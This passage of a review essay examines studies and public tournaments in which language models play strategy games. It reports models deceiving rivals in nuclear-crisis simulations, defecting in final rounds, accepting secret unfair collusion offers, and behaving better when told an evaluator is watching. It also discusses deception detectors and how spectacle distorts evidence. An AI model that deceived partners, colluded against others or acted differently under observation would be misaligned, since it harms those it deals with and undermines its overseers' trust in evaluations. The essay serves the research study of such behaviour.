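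Three models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 50% of the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear, 60% to 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. In the blog post *Shall we play a game?*, Payne quotes an explanation in which Claude wrote that its rival expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". This is good evidence of deliberate deception in the game, though the harness had told the models that signals and actions need not match.

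Payne's main example of cunning by GPT-5.2 is much weaker. After many turns of restraint, GPT-5.2 signaled a large nuclear campaign on what became the final turn, and it chose exactly that campaign. The simulation includes random accidents that replace a chosen action with a more extreme one, and one of these turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. The opponent could not have known that this was an accident, and anyone comparing only signals with outcomes would count an honest signal as a betrayal.

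The simulation is also partly a tournament, because Payne did not vary one factor at a time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also involved different crises, so the crises may explain some of the reversal.

### Cooperation and unfair alliances

The largest of these studies, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 826,990 decisions by 25 models in 38 standard games. Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F so that a model could not simply respond to the word "cooperate".

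The models played similarly in games of competition and coordination. For example, all 25 scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. But their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Three models illustrate the range. The last column covers the final round of ten-round games, when the other player can no longer retaliate.

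| Model | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round 9, then always defected. Its overall cooperation rate resembles that of a model that values cooperation, but a partner who trusted it in the last round would have lost every time. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the design can't distinguish this from Claude simply failing to apply the reasoning about last rounds.

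Comparisons between the cheaper and the strongest models are less reliable. The 16 mostly cheaper models played one another as well as fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, while the nine strongest played only fixed programs, once each per game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, so its overall cooperation rate depends heavily on whom it played. Different opponents may therefore explain part of the roughly 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheaper and stronger models. But GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash faced the same kinds of opponents and still had very different cooperation rates, 1.5% and 56.8%.

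Instructions can produce cooperation too. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) includes a game in which two bidders split a resource worth 2 in proportion to their bids, and each pays what it bid. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the resource and gains 0.5 after paying. If both bid only 0.1, each still receives half but gains 0.9, and the seller's income falls from 1 to 0.2. Copies of Gemini settled on the equilibrium when instructed to consider only the current round. They cut their bids together when given a prompt with an explanation of the advantage of low bids and a recommendation to match a cooperative opponent. This cooperation is also collusion against the seller, and it was largely suggested in the prompt.

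In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would accept an unfair advantage they were free to refuse. They offered each model a private way to coordinate with one other player in a competitive game, and told it that the arrangement was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. When four small open models played a bluffing card game with such arrangements, the partners largely stopped challenging each other's bluffs, and their average scores tripled.

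The two models that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted 49% to 100% of the time when a neutral description didn't mention that the advantage was unfair. An explicit ethical warning cut acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models. Accepting a neutral offer is weak evidence of willingness to cheat, because a player may reasonably assume that whatever the organizer offers is allowed. That assumption is much harder to defend when the player has been told the advantage is unfair. Most models also kept accepting when the offer no longer came from the game's designer.

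Newer models were more selective, but not consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6% of openly unfair offers of private communication but 68% of openly unfair offers of private advice. Claude Opus 5 accepted all the unfair communication offers and refused all the unfair advice offers.

### The role-play objection

Critics could accept all these numbers and still say that it was only a game. Olson and colleagues describe the problem with the idea of a "magic circle", a space with its own rules in which ordinary social obligations lapse. The argument runs as follows:

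1. The models know that they are playing a game.
2. Games permit lying.
3. Lies in a game therefore reveal nothing about how the models would behave in real use.

Models often seem able to recognize a test, as with the honesty test in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. But the researchers asked those models directly whether the prompts seemed realistic, and a model may not consider that question while it is playing. Ying and colleagues' bidding prompts never mentioned a game, and the models still made false claims in at least 84% of their proposals.

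Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. Zeng and Rudzicz told some models that an outside evaluator could inspect their decisions. Claude Opus 5 then accepted the openly unfair offer of private communication 20% of the time, down from 100%. Claude Sonnet 5 had always accepted the neutral version, but now always refused it. Sonnet 5 also refused when the prompt mentioned an evaluator who could *not* see its decision, so mentioning evaluation seems to have been enough. If models behave better when they suspect a test, experiments may understate how often they would collude elsewhere.

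The claim that games permit lying is true of poker and Werewolf, where everyone agrees to it, but less convincing for a bid to build a website. If permission to lie were the main reason models deceive, they should deceive most in settings that feel most like games. *LieCraft* gives this some support, since nine of its twelve models cooperated less in the fantasy game than they did on average. But average cooperation was lowest in the realistic finance setting.

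Some models may also be more likely than others to decide that a situation allows lying. That is itself a propensity, and it would matter in real negotiations, where people often disagree about how much exaggeration is acceptable.

A model that is knowingly playing a liar might be expected to mention it in its reasoning. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), an automated judge scored 20,428 broken promises by language models in games from 1 (no awareness of deceiving) to 5 (strategic awareness). Most scored low. This is evidence against the idea that the models were consciously acting a part, but it also makes it less clear that the broken promises were lies. However, the models may not have written down what they knew. When Ying and colleagues asked bidders to assess their own conduct, the bidders recognized all their deceptive behavior unless they had been encouraged to deceive. After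 such encouragement, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of it.

Even if the first two steps were true, the conclusion would follow only if lying in games and lying elsewhere had entirely separate causes. Two results suggest that they don't. Other researchers, working in different settings, had developed a method that makes models more honest by adjusting their internal activity. Casey and colleagues found that it also reduced deception in the four-room game. Olson and colleagues removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests from open models. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose to defect substantially more often, while Qwen and Llama changed less. Safety training for ordinary use therefore seems to affect choices in the game as well.

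Casey and colleagues add that their game resembles real use because each agent has a goal, some have private information, and none is told to deceive. The resemblance is incomplete because nobody outside the game loses anything. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would rank models by how often they deceive in a game and check whether the ranking predicts how often they mislead real customers. The role-play objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a figure such as 73% as a forecast for real use, but it does not show that behavior in games is irrelevant.

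### Where the results conflict

In both experiments and tournaments, models from different developers can behave very differently under the same rules, and some models respond to the length of a game. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round fits the earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where an older Gemini model nearly stopped cooperating in matches that were likely to end at once. Yao and colleagues' results, like the prompt changes in AI Diplomacy, show how easily instructions can change a model's apparent character.

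They conflict in several cases, even for the same model or family.

| Model | In a tournament | In another study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Cooperated in 87–96% of its prisoner's dilemma moves | Cooperated 50% of the time in Affonso's survey |
| GPT-5.5 | Never joined a price agreement in Vending-Bench Arena | Accepted every neutral offer in Zeng and Rudzicz's study |
| Claude models | Reportedly preferred peace in AI Diplomacy | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of Payne's games |

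GPT-4o mini may have cooperated more in the tournaments because the prompts named the game and no one knew which round would be last. It also faced different opponents in the survey. GPT-5.5 may treat price-fixing as illegal but a private arrangement in a card game as acceptable. The results for Claude involve different models and goals, and Payne's scenarios put leaders under heavy pressure to escalate. In each case, a general description such as "cooperative" or "peaceful" is too broad.

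Affonso found little difference between models in simple competitive games, but GPT-4 lost more than eight times as much as GPT-5.3 to the near-equilibrium poker program. These results may differ because a short game with a few options is too easy to separate strong players from weak ones, so the survey does not show that models compete equally well in harder games.

Experiments also lose some of what makes tournaments informative. A fixed program does not change its strategy to exploit its opponent's habits, as a strong rival would. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to count, and tournament entrants may do something nobody thought of. A researcher designing a test of cooperation would probably not have included Southampton's 60 coordinated programs, and a test of bargaining skill might well have left out prompt injection.

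Even a count of lies can miss most of the deception. Olson and colleagues classified the successful deceptive messages in their game and found that outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of them for any model. Most of the others influenced people's judgment or shifted blame to another player.

Researchers can combine the two methods by replaying the position in which a tournament tactic appeared, as Duffy and colleagues did with single moments in Diplomacy. For the Clocktower game in which the Demon accused its own teammate, they could replay the accusation many times, both against opponents who had seen the trick before and against those who had not. They could also give the Demon another promising plan that required no false claim and count how often it still lied.

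## How staging an event for an audience changes what it measures

Researchers design controlled experiments mainly for other researchers, but tournament organizers often want spectators too, which can affect the evidence even when the games are fair. Organizers choose formats and rules that are exciting to watch, writers pick the games they find worth describing, and developers may train models to do well in contests the public follows. A language model receives only what its harness sends it, so it can't show off for viewers, as a human player might, unless the prompt mentions them.

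### A livestream beside a leaderboard

When Kaggle added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026, it streamed a show on three mornings alongside the research contest, with commentary by the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and the poker players Nick Schulman, Doug Polk and Liv Boeree. According to Kelly, the top eight models on the poker leaderboard played a knockout, the second day added "highlight matches" from chess and Werewolf, and the last day included a chess match between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The leaderboard games, including a reported 900,000 hands of poker, ran without an audience.

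The chess match could not show which Gemini model was better, because telling them apart would take about 600 games. But it did not affect Kaggle's rankings, which come from the all-play-all games, as they did for its 2025 chess event.

Delaying the poker results for suspense may have done more harm. By the first morning, Kaggle had enough results to name its top eight models, but it didn't publish the full table until after the final, two days later. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the two Gemini 3 models held the top spots in all the rankings. Kelly had claimed this only for chess and Werewolf, and in poker GPT-5.2 ranked first and Gemini 3 Pro eighth. The mistake would have been easier to avoid if Kaggle had published the table on the first day.

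### Why lopsided chess openings measure better

In TCEC, the online championship for chess engines, software plays the first few moves of each game from a prepared list. In the top leagues, the organizers use openings that give one side an advantage, partly to please the audience.

TCEC explains in its FAQ that strong, closely matched engines would draw close to 90% of their games if they chose their own openings. They would also play the same few openings repeatedly. In a 100-game test between leading engines, 88% of the games fell under five codes in the standard classification of openings.

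Chess engines measure an advantage in pawns. Traditional engines give White an advantage of 0.15 to 0.20 in the normal starting position, while openings in TCEC's Premier League usually give one side 0.50 to 0.80. Most of the 50 openings in the 2025 Superfinal gave an advantage of 0.90 to 1.10, on the edge between a win and a draw, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025).

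The engines play each opening from both sides, and the two games best distinguish the stronger engine from the weaker one when the opening gives one side a moderate advantage.

| Opening | Likely results of the two games | Score for the stronger engine |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly level | Two draws | 1–1 |
| On the edge between a win and a draw | The stronger engine wins with the better side and draws with the worse | 1½–½ |
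| Hopelessly one-sided | Each engine wins with the better side | 1–1 |

TCEC gives the example of a 100-game match with 95 draws, which one engine wins by three victories to two. Five decisive games can't split evenly, so one engine would finish ahead even if the two were equally strong. The stronger engine is more likely to win when there are more decisive pairs.

Sadler explains in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the organizers of this 2020–21 match between Stockfish and Leela arranged the openings in order of increasing bias. After 70 games, each engine had five wins. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 games and lost three. The share of decisive games rose from 14% to 40%, and fatigue can't explain the increase because engines don't tire.

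If each of the last twelve decisive games had been a coin toss, a split at least as wide as 9–3 would happen about 15% of the time. The color swap makes such a split less likely between equal engines, because their wins with the better side tend to cancel out. Stockfish had also pulled away late in the previous season's match, so luck is not a very convincing explanation.

TCEC acknowledges that few engines would choose most of the lopsided openings themselves, so the match measures how well they handle assigned positions rather than how well they would play from the normal start. That seems a small drawback, since the lopsided openings let the match separate the two best engines. TCEC leaves the openings in its lower leagues unbiased because the engines there differ enough in strength to produce plenty of decisive games.

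Softmax deals every shuffled deck twice in a public poker league for AI agents, as the organizers of the 2006 computer poker competition did.

Rules that make a game more exciting to watch can also spoil it as evidence. The company Every listed "It's fun to watch" among its three reasons for staging AI Diplomacy. The standard prompt in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games told models to expand aggressively. Such a prompt makes games more eventful, but it also encourages the behavior that observers want to measure. TCEC's openings, by contrast, help and hinder both engines equally and include no instructions on how to play.

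### Two schemes out of 386 games

Highlights are a bigger problem for anyone studying deception. Patel illustrates the 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower with two schemes, the Demon's accusation of its own teammate and the trap set for the Saint, and calls them "just a couple of examples". Readers may conclude that current models routinely plot this well.

Suppose a scheme as good as these occurs in a fraction *f* of games. The chance that 386 games contain at least two of them is

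1 − (1 − *f*)^386 − 386*f*(1 − *f*)^385

| Share of games with such a scheme | Expected number in 386 games | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 6% |
| 0.5% | 1.9 | 58% |
| 1% | 3.9 | 90% |
| 5% | 19 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 193 | over 99.9% |

The two examples make a rate of one game in a thousand or lower unlikely, but they can't distinguish 1% from 50%. They also can't show which models scheme more, because a different model played evil in each game, and one chosen game per model isn't enough to compare them.

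Highlights probably also make schemes look more successful than they are, because writers are less likely to include failures that make dull stories, such as a Demon that accuses a teammate and is itself executed the next day. Even official highlights can include poor play, however. In a forum discussion of Kelly's announcement, one viewer described a featured Werewolf game in which the werewolf simply confessed in the last round.

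Reading a random sample of games would solve most of this. If someone read 100 randomly chosen games and found a scheme in 25, the estimated rate would be 25%, with a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. Patel's public game records make this possible.

Some organizers do report uneventful results. AI Digest runs AI Village, a public project in which language-model agents work on open-ended tasks. Its report *What Do We Tell the Humans?* says the organizers had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing a "smoking gun", a case where an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did. They more often found self-serving falsehoods whose intent was unclear. Not noticing a case is weaker evidence than a systematic count, but the report gives readers a sense of how much ordinary behavior surrounds any striking example.

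### Characters in a battle royale

Commentators and headline writers tend to give models personalities, such as the treacherous o3 and the peace-loving Claude of AI Diplomacy. A contest staged by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to more than 600 models, shows that such stories can go far beyond what the data support.

In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) put eleven models into 30 games of a battle royale, in which players look for weapons and fight until one is left. Players who stay outside a shrinking safe zone die. The article asks whether readers would want a robot running toward them to use Claude or Grok. Among other results, it presents Grok 4.1 Fast as a disciplined killer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a model that kept trying to make friends.

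| Model | Wins | Kills | Average score | Deaths in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 30 | 13.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 38 | 12.2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 26 | 9.0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 22 | 7.3 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 9 |

Grok's lead in wins is too large to be luck, because an average player would win about three games in 30. But the contest also awarded points for kills and high finishes, and Grok averaged less than one point per game more than GPT-5.4.

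The other ten models shared 16 wins, too few to rank them reliably. If all ten had been equally good, each would have had about a 19% chance of winning nothing, so on average about two would have finished without a win. Three did, and Liang lists this among the main findings. The chance that one of the ten would win five or more games, as Sonnet did, would have been about 16%.

Liang argues that Sonnet was subject to an "alignment tax", meaning that training it to be careful and helpful made it worse at the game. Liang cites Sonnet's repeated offers of truces, its seven games without a kill and its eight deaths in the zone. But Grok died in the zone 15 times, more than any other model, and Sonnet had the second-most wins and the fourth-most kills. Sonnet may still have lost games by being friendly, but showing that would require comparing it with a version that lacked this training, or at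 least comparing these games with ones in which the prompt told it not to seek allies.

To bring out each model's personality, Liang let the models edit two files between games, one for a persona and one for notes. The harness added the persona to every prompt in the next game. Grok named itself ZoneReaper and described itself as a "Shadowy fringe predator", so some of its aggression in later games may have come from following that persona.

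The files also mean that the 30 games were not independent. Grok discovered within a few games that it could kill opponents by ramming them with a car, wrote this down and kept doing it. A lucky discovery in an early game could therefore have helped it win many later ones. Running the series several times from blank files would show whether Grok usually finds such a tactic.

The article's claim about price is wrong. It says the cheapest model beat the most expensive one by a factor of 27 in cost per win. According to Liang's own figures, Grok cost $12.57 over the 30 games, more than Qwen3.6 Plus ($11.57), Mistral Small ($10.00) and DeepSeek V4 Flash ($4.11).

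Liang calls 30 games "the floor of what's useful" and says that the results don't settle whether careful training is good or bad. Replays of every game and the files the models wrote are public. But a reader who remembers only the robot will have learned more about two characters than about the results. The story also obscured the result when news reports credited Claude Opus 5 with winning a vending contest through collusion, though it had come second.

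### When the organizer has a stake

An organizer may also benefit from a particular result. Google owns Kaggle and makes the Gemini models, which led Game Arena's chess and Werewolf leaderboards in February 2026. Kelly's post nevertheless calls the platform "independent".

There is no sign that Google rigged the results, and OpenAI models came first in both the 2025 chess exhibition and the poker table. A more likely problem is that developers unintentionally tailor a harness to the models they know well by testing it on those models as they adjust it. The choice of harness can matter a great deal, as it did for Qwen3.8-Max in the study of ten board games.

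Outsiders can check for this by rerunning the matches in Google's open-source harnesses, or by changing the prompts to see whether the ranking holds. In poker, GPT-5.2 also came first in Vals AI's separate games at ten-seat tables. Kaggle's two-player games are different enough that this only partly confirms its result, but it makes it less likely that Kaggle's harness alone put GPT-5.2 on top.

The nearest outside comparison for Werewolf is Clocktower Radio's table, but it covers a different game and so can't confirm Google's lead. An independent rerun of Kaggle's Werewolf games would be a much better test.

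OpenRouter sells access to models from many developers, so it has little reason to favor Grok over Claude. But it also offers software that chooses a model for customers, which gives it a reason to tell them that the best model depends on the task. Liang draws that conclusion from the battle royale and then discusses the software. The conclusion helps sell the product, though it may well be right, since GPT-5.4 led in kills and Grok in wins.

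Disclosure is easier when the organizer names the people who make the choices. TCEC's FAQ, for example, names the two people who select its openings and mentions that one of them used to advise the makers of the chess programs Rebel and Rybka.

### Does a ranking of liars encourage lying?

Some readers objected to Werewolf as soon as Kaggle announced it. One commenter on Kelly's post pointed out that lying and manipulation are often the key to winning and asked, "We really want models climbing this benchmark?"

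In Every's article about AI Diplomacy, the project's organizer writes that AI labs optimize for whatever people consider an important metric. If a model does something well only 10% of the time, developers can train the next model on those successes until it succeeds at least 90% of the time. In Werewolf, those successes would include lies that kept a werewolf from being voted out.

Kelly had already given Google DeepMind's defense in the announcement. Each model has to play both the deceiver and the truth-seeker, so researchers can test how well it detects manipulation and manipulates others, without the stakes of real-world use. Kelly calls this research fundamental to building agents that protect people from bad actors.

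*Among Us*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference, gives this defense some support. It had 18 language models play another game of hidden roles, also called Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and try to avoid being voted out. The researchers trained simple detectors on the internal activity of models told to pretend to be dishonest. The detectors also worked in settings they had not been trained on, rating a deceptive statement as more suspicious than an honest one over 95% of the time. The study also found that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it. If ordinary training already has this effect, researchers have good reason to measure it.

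But the researchers could do all this with game logs and access to the models' internal activity, without a public contest to see which model wins most often. Google's argument is therefore a good reason to have models play Werewolf, but a weaker reason to publish a ranking and advertise first place.

Whether such a ranking would reward better liars depends on what it measures. Mirakhor (2026) tested 21 model families in more than 8,700 games based on Among Us and found that ratings derived from win rates tracked how well crewmates detected impostors but did not track how well impostors deceived. A developer training a model for a higher rating might therefore gain more by improving its detection than its lying. That makes the critics' fear less pressing, but it also makes the ratings a poor way to monitor deception. Werewolf may be different, since an impostor in Among Us can also win by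 killing crewmates unseen.

The commenters don't identify any lab that has trained a model to rank higher in the Werewolf table. But Google promoted its models' lead there, so developers evidently see some value in ranking high. Kaggle could reduce the incentive by replacing the single rating with separate scores for detecting and deceiving, and displaying the detection score more prominently, so that developers could compete publicly to build models that are hard to fool.

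### Keeping the show from spoiling the data

Organizers can keep the commentators and highlights and still produce useful evidence. Publishing every game, including the dull ones, lets others check the organizer's account against random samples. The logs should contain the full prompts and any notes that carry over between games. Without Liang's persona files, for example, nobody could tell that Grok was reading a description it had written of itself as a predator.

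Organizers should also fix the rules and the scoring before play begins. Liang plans to do this in a successor to the battle royale, giving every entrant the same map, scoring formula, eleven opponents and 30 starting setups. That would make scores comparable, but if the setups are public, entrants can tune their agents to them. TCEC avoids this in its Superfinal by preparing a new set of openings each season.

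The organizer should publish the all-play-all table no later than the first broadcast, with the number of games and the margins of error. This would reduce the suspense somewhat, but viewers and reporters could see at once whether a knockout result agreed with the larger set of games.

A table of wins can't show how often agents lied or kept promises, so someone has to count those acts, using definitions written before anyone reads the games. Mirakhor also asked agents for their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, which produced eight measures of how well they detected, deceived and influenced one another and kept track of the facts.

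The same method would work in Clocktower. Suppose each villager estimates the chance that Harper is the Demon before and after Harper accuses a teammate. If the average falls from 60% to 20%, the accusation probably misled the village, even if the evil team later loses. The harness would have to keep these answers out of the players' later prompts so that the questions didn't make the villagers more suspicious. Bailis and colleagues similarly kept their trial votes from affecting the game.
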